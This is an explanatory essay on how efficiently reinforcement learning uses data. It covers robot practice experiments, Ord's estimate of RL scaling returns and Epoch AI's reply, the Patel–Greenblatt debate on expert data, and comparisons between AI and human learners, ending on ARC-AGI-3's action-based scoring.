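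In simulation, practice multiplied success rates by at least 1.5 and took fewer episodes than 2% of the full set of demonstrations. Most of the policies had learned from only part of that set. A policy trained on a tenth of the demonstrations succeeded about 45% of the time. Practice episodes equal in number to 1% of the full set, or a tenth of what this policy had seen, raised its success rate to about 75%. Training on eight times as many demonstrations instead raised it only to about 60%.

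The full set contains roughly 85,000 demonstrations of moving one block to another. Some 850 episodes of practice therefore produced twice as much improvement as about 60,000 additional demonstrations.

The results on real robots were similar. Policies trained on 20% and on 80% of the real demonstrations both succeeded about 62% to 63% of the time, so quadrupling the human data made almost no difference to the success rate. After about 20 hours of practice on three or four robots, both succeeded 87% to 88% of the time. The practice added about 3% to the number of episodes in the full set. One person could watch all the robots, whereas collecting demonstrations requires one person per robot. The evidence on real block-pushing comes from three runs, which agree closely.

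In a harder simulated task, two arms had to fit a peg into a socket. A policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 2,500 practice episodes did better than one trained on 10,000 demonstrations, and about as well as one trained on 15,000. Practice therefore halved the number of episodes needed, a worthwhile saving but much smaller than the one for pushing blocks. The advantage of practice was greatest where adding demonstrations had nearly stopped improving the policy.

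Demonstrations may stop helping because the demonstrators are imperfect. Ghasemipour and colleagues illustrated this with a toy problem in which the demonstrations visited five unnecessary points before going to the target. Imitation learning reproduced the detours, but reinforcement learning soon removed most of them.

Pretraining made the practice efficient. When the network that predicted the remaining steps started from random weights, practice brought little improvement with small sets of demonstrations. Separately pretrained vision and language networks did better, and PaLI, which was pretrained on images and text together, did best. Practice with PaLI and 20% of the demonstrations produced better policies than practice with the separately pretrained networks and 80% of the demonstrations.

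### Generalisation and forgetting

Reaching a target score with few samples is less useful if the training damages other skills. Thinking Machines tested for such damage by teaching Qwen3-8B the contents of the company's internal documents.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After SFT on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After SFT on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
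| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

In the last row, the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B and the prompts were ordinary chat requests, unrelated to the documents. The student recovered almost all of its lost skill and kept what it had learned from the documents.

SFT lowered instruction following even when the training examples were the model's own outputs. These examples match the model exactly on average, but a finite batch never does, so each update moves the model a little. The remaining examples then come from a slightly different model than the one being trained, and the errors accumulate. In RL and on-policy distillation, the current model generates new answers throughout training, which prevents this drift.

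Thinking Machines cites research in which RL causes less forgetting than SFT for this reason. *DeepSeek-R1* supports this only partly. R1-Zero's RL rewarded correct answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 87.1% to 88.8%. Its instruction-following score fell from 58.6% to 46.6%, and the only instruction following that the training had rewarded was the use of a simple answer format. The Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights also got slightly worse at mathematics during its final training stages, SFT followed by RL on general tasks, with its AIME 2024 score falling from 83.8% to 81.4%.

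RL also has trouble teaching a model new facts. A model that has never read a company's documents will almost never guess their contents, so RL has few correct answers to reinforce. Supervised training on the documents supplies the facts directly.

### Better odds or new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably, which is often called elicitation. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RL only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, it should raise pass@1 but leave pass@k unchanged for large k.

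Yang and colleagues' comparison is consistent with the view that RL elicits abilities a model already has. RL raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% but left pass@64 unchanged, at 90.0% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025. On-policy distillation raised pass@64 to 93.3% and 86.7%, respectively, which suggests that a teacher can supply solutions the student would not find alone.

These results are based on few problems. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 90.0% is 27 problems and 83.3% is 25. On-policy distillation raised the count by one in each year. RL had little room to improve pass@64, because only three problems were unsolved in one year and five in the other. The starting model had already learned from larger models' solutions, so the test is weak evidence of what RL does to a model fresh from pretraining.

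The answer also depends on k. Suppose RL raises the pass rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. The original model would have only a 0.6% chance of solving it in 64 attempts, so by pass@64 RL has added an ability. In 100,000 attempts the original model would almost certainly solve it, so by that measure RL has only raised the probability of success. A language model gives nearly every possible answer some tiny probability, so almost any ability counts as already present if k is large enough. For sample efficiency, it matters more whether the first successes come within a feasible number of episodes.

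Elicitation explains short runs and the one-problem result well. It explains long runs less convincingly, because the policy keeps changing and success on easy problems can bring harder ones within reach. In R1-Zero's training, the word "wait", a sign that the model was reconsidering, hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after update 8,000, by which point the model had made about 4 million attempts. However, DeepSeek doubled the permitted answer length at update 8,200, which gave the model more room to reconsider, so the timing is not clean evidence of a late discovery.

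Recent pretraining text may also include the outputs of reasoning models, so RL could be bringing out reasoning that the model had already read. To exclude this, DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates, it solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. The improvement therefore did not depend on pretraining on another model's reasoning. However, the pretraining text still contained plenty of mathematics written by people, who also check their work and start again.

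One of the robot experiments is harder to describe as elicitation. Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which spins instead of moving forward when pushed in the wrong place. In about eight hours of practice on two robots, the policy learned to push the banana at the middle or the tips, and its success rate rose from 63% to 85%. The policy could already push objects, and it succeeded often enough at the start for RL to have something to reinforce, but none of the human demonstrations had included a banana.

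## How frontier models are trained

The companies with the strongest models disclose very little about how much RL they use. Most of what outsiders know comes from technical reports by developers that release their models' weights and from a few charts that OpenAI and xAI showed at product launches.

### What the technical reports contain

The R1-Zero run described earlier is unusually well documented. It started from DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek reports took 14.8 trillion tokens and about 2.66 million GPU-hours to pretrain. The 101,000 GPU-hours of RL added roughly 4% to that compute.

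R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over the first 8,000 updates. If they averaged 6,000 tokens, which is a guess, the run's 5.3 million answers contained about 32 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the number used in pretraining. Each RL token would then have taken about 18 times as many GPU-hours as a pretraining token, probably in large part because a model generates text more slowly than it processes existing text.

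The reports of 2026 describe the order of the training stages in detail but give less information about the scale of RL. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *IQuest-Q1* do not give the number of episodes, the number of attempts per task or the share of computation used for RL. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer gives a rough indication of scale for Kimi K3 (2026), a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Training agents with RL took 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where an agent can run commands. Research notes on the release, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), list the training stages.

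| Model | Before RL | RL stage | Published size of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, no fine-tuning | One model | 5.3 million episodes, in groups of 16 per problem; about 4% of pretraining's GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion tokens of pretraining, then fine-tuning of each specialist | Separate specialists, then distillation from more than ten teachers | Not given |
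| IQuest-Q1 | 29 trillion tokens of pretraining and mid-training, then more than 290 billion of fine-tuning | Separate experts, then distillation from four teachers | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | Pretraining in four stages, on texts of up to 1 million tokens, then fine-tuning | Nine experts, then distillation from several teachers | 51 million sandboxes |

If each of Kimi K3's sandboxes held one episode, its RL used about ten times as many episodes as R1-Zero's. This estimate is uncertain because one episode might use several sandboxes, and RL on plain mathematics uses none.

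All three 2026 developers train several experts with RL and then combine them through on-policy distillation. DeepSeek used this to replace the stage in which its previous version learned many skills at once through RL. Its method also gets more from each token than the one described earlier, because the student matches the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, not just for the token it generated. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, matching only the generated token gives noisier updates and often makes training unstable. Any estimate of RL's share for such a model has to include every expert's runs, even when several experts differ only in how long they may reason.

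Episodes have also become longer. DeepSeek built its RL software to handle sequences of a million tokens, about a hundred times the length of R1-Zero's later answers. In longer episodes, a single reward at the end provides even less information per token. The *IQuest-Q1* developers partly offset this by adding rewards for segments of a long task, but only where they can measure progress.

Supervised training no longer uses only human text. During mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the IQuest developers had an agent attempt tasks in more than a million environments built from code repositories. They kept the valid, complete records and trained the new model to predict them. DeepSeek also added records of agents at work during mid-training. Some of the 29 trillion "supervised" tokens in the table therefore came from model activity, so a comparison between RL and human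 data that relies on such totals will overstate the contribution of human writing.

Developers are also still scaling up pretraining. DeepSeek more than doubled its number of pretraining tokens between V3 and V4. Moonshot pretrained *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images.

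### Ord's estimate of the returns to RL

In the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord tried to measure how much RL computation improves performance. The essay compares it with inference computation, which a finished model uses to write its answers.

OpenAI introduced o1 with two graphs of its accuracy on AIME, one against RL computation and the other against computation per answer. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and unnumbered, and each covered a factor of about 100. The paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reproduces a labelled copy that confirms the factor.

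A hundredfold increase in computation per answer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL computation raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Accuracy rose about half as much with each tenfold increase in RL computation, so going from 20% to 80% would take about four tenfold increases instead of two, or a factor of roughly 10,000. This is a rough estimate, and calculating directly from the rounded percentages gives about 4,300.

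A graph from the launch of o3, o1's successor, gives some confirmation. Over the combined training of the two models, RL computation grew about 10,000-fold and accuracy on another version of AIME rose from 26% to 88%. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to get the same score, as one would expect if ten times as much RL is worth three times as much inference. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but this is weaker evidence because Ord has no independent figure for GPT-5's RL computation and infers a tenfold increase from the pattern itself.

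Ord then estimates how much RL would match one step in the GPT series:

1. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the one before.
2. Two earlier studies suggest that matching 100 times as much training takes about 1,000 times as much inference, or three tenfold increases.
3. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so it needs six, or a factor of 1,000,000.

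Small errors in this chain change the answer a lot because they affect exponents. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as inference, instead of twice as many, the answer would be about 32,000. One of the two studies behind the second step measured the trade-off in board games, and the result may not carry over to language models.

RL was nonetheless good value at first. In Ord's example, the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than their base models, and using ten times as much RL raised the extra cost to about 10%. That tenfold increase gave the same benefit as tripling the tokens in every answer, which would have tripled the cost of running the model for all its users.

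Scaling up RL adds little to total training compute only while RL uses much less compute than pretraining. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. From there, ten times as much RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A further millionfold increase would multiply it by about a million, which Ord calculates would require five new data centres for every GPU in xAI's existing one. In the paper version, Ord expects perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning from 10 or 100 times as much RL, after which scaling RL further will require large increases in total training compute.

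### Measured scaling curves

Public experiments on how RL scales are much smaller than the runs behind Ord's charts, but their methods and axes are known. Dhillon, Brandfonbrener, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare design choices. They fitted their results with an S-shaped curve, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes as

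```
score(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)
```

C is the RL computation so far, r₀ the score before RL, and A the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain. B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Suppose a hypothetical model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, a B of 1 and a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours. It would score 24% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. The first two tenfold increases in compute each add about 16 points, and the third adds about 3. A straight line through the middle of the curve, like the lines in OpenAI's graphs, would overstate the later gains.

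Dhillon and colleagues fitted the curve to the early part of a run and used it to predict the rest. The later results closely followed the prediction in a 100,000 GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion weights and a 50,000 GPU-hour run on a larger model. The larger model matched the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL computation, and the survey identifies model size as the choice that mattered most. Longer answers and larger batches raised the performance ceiling but slowed early progress. A team that compares methods only in short runs could therefore choose one that performs worse in a long run.

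A later paper, *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), deals with how best to scale the part of RL computation that goes into sampling attempts.

### Objections to the estimate

Ord notes that poor returns fit with how little information RL receives, but a constant inefficiency doesn't explain why each further tenfold increase in compute adds so little. If RL were 10,000 times less efficient throughout training, C_mid would be 10,000 times larger and B would stay the same. The first gains would take more compute, but on a logarithmic axis the curve would only move four tenfold steps to the right, without becoming any flatter.

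The inefficiency flattens the curve only if it gets worse as training continues, which could happen if answers get longer. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, roughly as in R1-Zero, total tokens grow with the square of the number of episodes, so 100 times as much computation produces only 10 times as many episodes. If the score rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in episodes, it then rises half as much with each tenfold increase in computation as it would if answer length were constant.

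That accounts for a factor of two in the number of tenfold increases. Ord's comparison with pretraining implies a factor of three, since RL needs six tenfold increases where pretraining needs two. Developers can also control how much answers lengthen, and DeepSeek penalises length to different degrees when it trains its experts.

Running out of new tasks could also flatten the curve. A model trained repeatedly on the same problems improves more on those problems than on the test. In the early years, adding RL computation was cheaper than adding tasks, so a shortage of tasks may explain some of the flattening in OpenAI's graphs. If so, more tasks would steepen the curve.

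Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts much of Ord's account in its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). It agrees that using more inference is often cheaper than doing more RL when a model can already solve a task, and that RL unlocks harder tasks largely by helping models make good use of longer outputs. But it considers the evidence for the factor of 10,000 weak, because Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts without numbers. The labelled copy in Ord's paper supplies the numbers, but the slopes still rest on few points.

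Epoch AI's stronger argument is that the slope depends on the algorithm. In one graph by Dhillon and colleagues, their recipe has more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks. If frontier RL has improved that much since o1, the rise from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much computation instead of 10,000, and the millionfold figure would fall to about 1,000. These experiments used far less computation than o1 or o3, so the calculation illustrates how much the slope matters and is not a new estimate. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to optimise RL while it accounted for so little of the cost.

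Its other objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance is falling. In April 2025, one OpenAI model used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. That December, another used about 5 million to get a similar score. The later model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, and warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small distilled models. Falling costs make Ord's conclusion less of an economic problem, but they are not evidence that RL itself has become more efficient.

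Models have improved a great deal since Ord wrote, thanks to better algorithms, more tasks and more pretraining as well as additional RL. The slope is therefore a poor guide to the overall pace of progress, but the improvement does not refute it, because it applies to one family of models at one company, with the algorithms and tasks the company had at the time.

### The market in expert work

RL needs tasks and a way to score them, and an industry now sells both. It mainly sells three kinds of product. Demonstrations are worked examples for supervised fine-tuning. Rubrics are lists of criteria that a person or model can use to grade an answer that has no single correct form. Environments are tasks packaged with the files, software and checks an agent needs to practise them.

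Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host and writer, describes the market for training data written by experts in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Mercor and Surge, two companies in this market, have advertised for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to produce market research. By Patel's account, teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and rubrics and explain their reasoning. The industry earns billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions.

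The technical reports place more emphasis on tasks that models help build. The *IQuest-Q1* developers generate tasks from code repositories, documents and cleaned usage logs, and use their own model to construct the environments. They estimate difficulty from repeated attempts and make the easy tasks harder. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the model being trained also grades answers against rubrics, and RL trains its grading. DeepSeek reports that this works with only a small, varied set of human annotations, whereas the older approach of training a separate grader required a great many.

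None of this shows how much human work went into the leading closed models. A company has less reason to publish how much expert data it buys if it buys a lot.

### Data or method

Patel argues that more and better data, along with the computation to produce it, has been the main source of progress. On this view, RL is a way of making data. A company uses computation to generate attempts until a checker finds good ones, then trains the model to produce them. Because the model must already have some chance of success (the coverage requirement in learning theory), someone has to supply demonstrations in every field where it starts with none.

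Patel's main evidence is how quickly competitors catch up. Epoch AI found that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. A competitor can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers through its public interface, but can't copy its architecture or training tricks that way. Patel infers that data must matter more than either.

Many training methods are public, so rapid catching up could result from copied data, shared methods or both. According to codepointer, Moonshot released code for Kimi K3's attention mechanism, its sandboxes and the communication between its processors. The IQuest developers say that their RL design draws on those of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4. *Kimi K3* reports that the model has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, and attributes this to its architecture and better training and data recipes.

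Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took the opposite view in a 2026 interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*). He thinks that removing the last two doublings of expert data would not have made a huge difference. He says RL environments are much better than in 2024, mainly because developers have learned which ones to build and how to structure them, and because AI systems do much of the building.

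Greenblatt similarly argues that pretraining datasets improved between 2019 and 2026 mostly because researchers learned how to collect, filter and select web pages, and very little because companies paid experts to write more. Greenblatt counts this curation as an advance in method because a team can study it with GPUs and without experts.

*IQuest-Q1* describes an example of curation. The model kept failing when software tools had unfamiliar names and parameters. An agent built on the model traced the failures through 6,054 tool calls to training records that nearly all used one format, some of them inconsistently. The agent cleaned the records, generated more varied ones and prepared a training run of 2.35 billion tokens, while people approved the main decisions. This required no new demonstrations from experts, but *IQuest-Q1* does not report how much the model improved.

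Patel and Greenblatt also disagreed about what spending shows. Patel cited a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments. Greenblatt replied that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computation as on data, so by this reasoning computation matters more. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. Both replies are sound, since an input can be indispensable despite a small share of spending, and a high price doesn't show that it is the main cause of growth. Total spending doesn't show what one more dollar spent on either data or computation would have bought, which is what matters for comparing them.

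Part of the dispute between Patel and Greenblatt is about what counts as data. Data explains much of the progress in pretraining if a better filter for web pages counts as better data, but less if the filter counts as a better method. They disagree more substantially about expert work. Patel doubts that anyone could have made GPT-3.5 good at coding in 2022 without human experts. Greenblatt expects that today's methods, with internet text and a tiny amount of expert data, would do quite well against 2024 methods with a great deal of expert data.

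The history of released models cannot show how much RL and human-generated data each contributed to their improvement, because computation, staff, methods and data all grew together. It can rule out strong claims, such as that RL produces no improvement at scale or that only the company with the most expert data can build a good model. Measuring each input's contribution requires changing that input while holding the others fixed.

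Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are running such an experiment. They combine each year's best training recipe since 2019 with 2026 data, and each year's data with the current recipe. The improvement credited to each may still depend on which is counted first. Suppose the old recipe with old data scores 1 on an efficiency measure, new data alone raises the score to 3, the new recipe alone raises it to 4, and both together raise it to 20. New data then improves efficiency by a factor of 3 if it is added before the new recipe and by a factor of 5 if it is added after.

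The experiment also compares whole datasets, so it will not separate the effect of curation from the effect of paid expert work. To separate them, a developer would have to post-train the same model twice with the same methods and amount of computation, once with the expert demonstrations, rubrics and tasks it bought and once without them.

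## Comparisons with human learners

People learn languages, driving and new games from far less data than AI systems use. Gu's *More learning, less data* takes this as proof that some combination of learning algorithm, objective and architecture can learn from less data than current models need. The size of the gap between people and AI systems depends on what counts as a person's data and whether both reach the same level of skill.

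The most quoted version of the comparison is in Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Patel estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At one token per word, 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times what a person takes in by adulthood, and 200 trillion is a million times as much.

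Patel also gives the example of driving, which a teenager can learn in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's first 16 years of life are counted. According to a June 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, which disputes comparisons of this kind, Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software, and Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's miles would take about 3,600 times the waking hours in 16 years, which is within Patel's range. Waymo's would take only about 70 times those hours, so Waymo reaches the range only if its billions of simulated miles are also counted.

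These totals show how much data the companies collected, which may be far more than their systems needed. The people and the systems also reach different levels of skill. After 20 hours, a teenager is a novice driver, while a driverless taxi has to work without anyone at the wheel. Language models predict the next word better than people do, and they contain information on far more subjects than anyone could read about in a lifetime. Some of the extra data therefore supplies knowledge that no single person has.

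### Evolution and the genome

One objection is that evolution pretrained the human brain over billions of years, so counting only a lifetime's data is unfair. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model's weights. Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, with only 1–2% coding for proteins, compared with terabytes for frontier models. The genome's actual size is about 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters is one of four and so needs only two bits.

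This rules out inherited weights but not inherited assumptions, which can be very compact. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filters to every part of an image, so it doesn't have to learn what a ladder looks like separately for each position. This rule takes a few lines of code and greatly reduces the data needed. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning procedure and good loss functions, which measure the error that learning reduces.

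On that view, evolution played the same role as AI researchers, who also try many training procedures and keep the ones that work. Leaving evolution out of the human total is then fair if the AI total also leaves out data from researchers' discarded experiments.

Patel also points out that evolution can't explain why a pretrained model still needs so much data to learn each new skill, when an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors to teach them.

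### Sight, hearing and touch

Children also see, hear, touch and move. Patel estimates that all this experience might come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still hundreds of times less than a frontier model's text. The LessWrong essay counts bits instead and concludes that children receive more data than a model does. It estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits per second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the waking hours of the first 12 years. That is about 15 times as much as 40 trillion tokens of text contain, at about 4 bits of information per token.

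The two estimates disagree because one counts tokens and the other counts bits from the eyes. A hundred billion tokens over 18 years is about 260 per waking second, so the estimates would match only if each token represented about 45,000 bits. Most of those bits repeat what the eyes sent a moment before, and neither total measures how much a child learns from the input.

Patel replies to the objection without choosing a unit. People who are blind or deaf may lack skills tied to the missing sense, but they have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who take in language only through signing and reading also get far fewer than 200 million words.

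This is good evidence that general intelligence does not depend on any one sense. It is weaker evidence that sensory experience doesn't matter, because a blind child still learns about objects by touching them and moving around them. Estimates of how much sensory input a blind child still receives vary widely. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, recalls that vision makes up more than 99% of sensory data, while the LessWrong essay's guess is that the other senses together carry about as much as vision.

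### Brain size

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. Patel puts frontier models at about 5 trillion weights. Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, so size might explain why people learn from so little. Patel tests this with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 with their language model Chinchilla:

```
loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β
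```

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains no matter how large the model and dataset are. The second term is the error from having too few weights, and the third is from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to the results of more than 400 training runs.

Training takes computation roughly in proportion to N × D. A model is compute-optimal if no other split between weights and data would give a lower loss for the same computation. The steps from there to the largest possible saving are short:

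1. Raising N by 1% and lowering D by 1% leaves the computation unchanged. It reduces the size term by about α% and increases the data term by about β%.
2. At the best split, these two changes cancel, so α × (size term) = β × (data term). The size term therefore equals β/α times the data term.
3. With unlimited weights, the size term disappears. The data term can then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss returns to its old value.
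4. The data term is proportional to 1/D^β, so the number of tokens can fall by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

| | α | β | 1 + β/α | Reduction in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original constants (2022) | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.82 | 8.5 times |
| Corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 0.348 | 0.366 | 2.05 | 7.1 times |

The limit doesn't depend on E, A or B, so it is the same for small and large compute-optimal models. Scaling a model up to the size of a brain would save less data than the limit. With 20 times as many weights, a compute-optimal model would need about a quarter as much data.

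Many developers train a model on more data than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Unlimited weights would save more data in that case. With the corrected constants, a model with unlimited weights could in principle use about 29 times less data to match the loss of a model trained on ten times the optimal amount for its size. This saving is still far smaller than a factor of 50,000.

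The calculation extrapolates the formula far beyond the models used to fit it, the largest of which had about 16 billion weights. A synapse may also do more or less than a weight, and a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in a particular skill. The result is strong evidence that, if today's models keep following this curve, enlarging them would not be enough to match people. It does not show what a differently designed system of the brain's size could do.

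### Games without familiar cues

A person starting a new video game already knows a lot about it. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, and carries a key to a door. They then made versions with the graphics redrawn to hide familiar cues, but left the underlying game unchanged. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

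| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Objects with misleading pictures, such as an ice cream for a spike | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Empty space filled with textures that resemble platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
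| All object cues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

Knowing that separate objects are worth investigating helped people more than knowing what a key is for. When every cue was hidden, they moved almost at random, and many said they could finish the game only by memorising it.

Dubey and colleagues compared people with an RL agent on a smaller game, because the agent could not solve the larger one. People needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with altered ones. The agent needed about 4 million with either. Changing the graphics to hide what things were, which things were objects or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to the agent. Making things of the same kind look different nearly doubled the training it needed, probably because it used a convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption that things that look alike behave alike.

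Hiding all the cues slowed people about 11-fold. As a rough estimate, if the same slowdown applied to the smaller game, people would need about 33,000 key presses, and the agent would still need 120 times as many. Familiar pictures therefore explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. The remaining 120-fold gap can't be attributed to the learning algorithm alone, because the players still knew how gravity works, what arrow keys do and that games have goals. Many players also gave up on the hardest version, so the true average time to finish it is probably longer than 20 minutes.

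Prior knowledge can also be harmful. In a simple game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards, all 30 players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Games learned with built-in concepts

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did the reverse and gave a program some of the knowledge that people bring to games. Their program, EMPA, starts with the concepts of objects, agents, goals and contact between things. It looks for the set of rules that best explains what it has observed, uses them to plan ahead, and deliberately brings together objects that it has not yet seen touch.

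"Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning" compared the reinforcement learning agent EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. It measured efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. A player who completes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, while one who completes two of the five in 250,000 steps scores about 1,600 times lower. EMPA was within a factor of ten of people's efficiency on 79 games and did better than people on about two-thirds of the 90. Double DQN, a standard deep RL method, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

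People usually finished these games within 1,000 actions, when Double DQN was still acting at random. EMPA also failed at many of the games when Tsividis and colleagues replaced its planned exploration with random exploration.

EMPA had an easier problem than the other players because it received a list of the objects and their positions instead of an image, and it wrote its rules in part of the language that the designers had used to write the games. With ten kinds of object, that language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, but about 125 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of them. The experiment shows that a program with suitable concepts can learn games as fast as people do, but it doesn't show how a program could acquire those concepts or how much data that would take.

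### Equal amounts of data

The LessWrong essay attributes most of the gap between people and deep learning to four causes:

- People bring priors (assumptions from evolution and earlier experience), while many AI systems start from random weights.
- The brain probably uses model-based RL, which language models lack. Atari agents that practise inside a learned model can do well after two hours of real play.
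- Brains are larger than most networks, especially those that run on a car's computer. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each.
- Developers have had so much text that they had little reason to get the most out of each example.

The essay concludes that no major ingredient is missing from deep learning, and that the known ways to close the gap mostly require more computation.

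In a reply, Byrnes agreed that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with Waymo's whole dataset is unfair, but argued that a fair comparison would still leave a gap. He said no existing general learning algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from 30 hours in real cars, even after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. If one could, he argued, companies would have used it, since that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

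The essay's author replied that there was a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing Atari agent, with a few known improvements and about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person. The author also agreed that some ideas are still missing, especially for world models that transfer to new situations. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, which is much less than a childhood but nearly 600 times a learner's 30 hours, so even this hopeful guess doesn't match what Byrnes describes.

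Nobody has run the equal-data experiment. Byrnes infers from the absence of such a system that the algorithm doesn't exist, which is reasonable but not conclusive, because the training might be too expensive. The essay is strongest on comparisons with untrained networks, where much of the gap does come from prior knowledge. Byrnes's point is harder to answer because it also allows the machine prior training comparable to a human childhood.

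They also disagreed about imagined practice. An agent that replays old experience or plays in a learned model needs fewer real steps, but Byrnes objects that people have to fit mental rehearsal into the same lifetime as their real experience. A person replaying a memory takes in little from the world. Counting only real experience is appropriate when it is scarce, as it is for a robot, but it is a weaker measure of whether the machine learns as efficiently as a brain.

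### Counting a model's actions against people's

Modern language models start a new game with some prior knowledge, as people do, so the game is a fairer test for them than for an untrained network. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced 135 such games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize (2025) acknowledged that the idea of scoring players by their number of actions came from work by Tsividis and colleagues.

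Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it. For each level, the score compares the model's number of actions with a typical person's:

```
level score = (person's actions / model's actions)²
```

If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and a level score can't go far above 100%. The human standard was at first the second-best player, but the foundation changed it to the median player in April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

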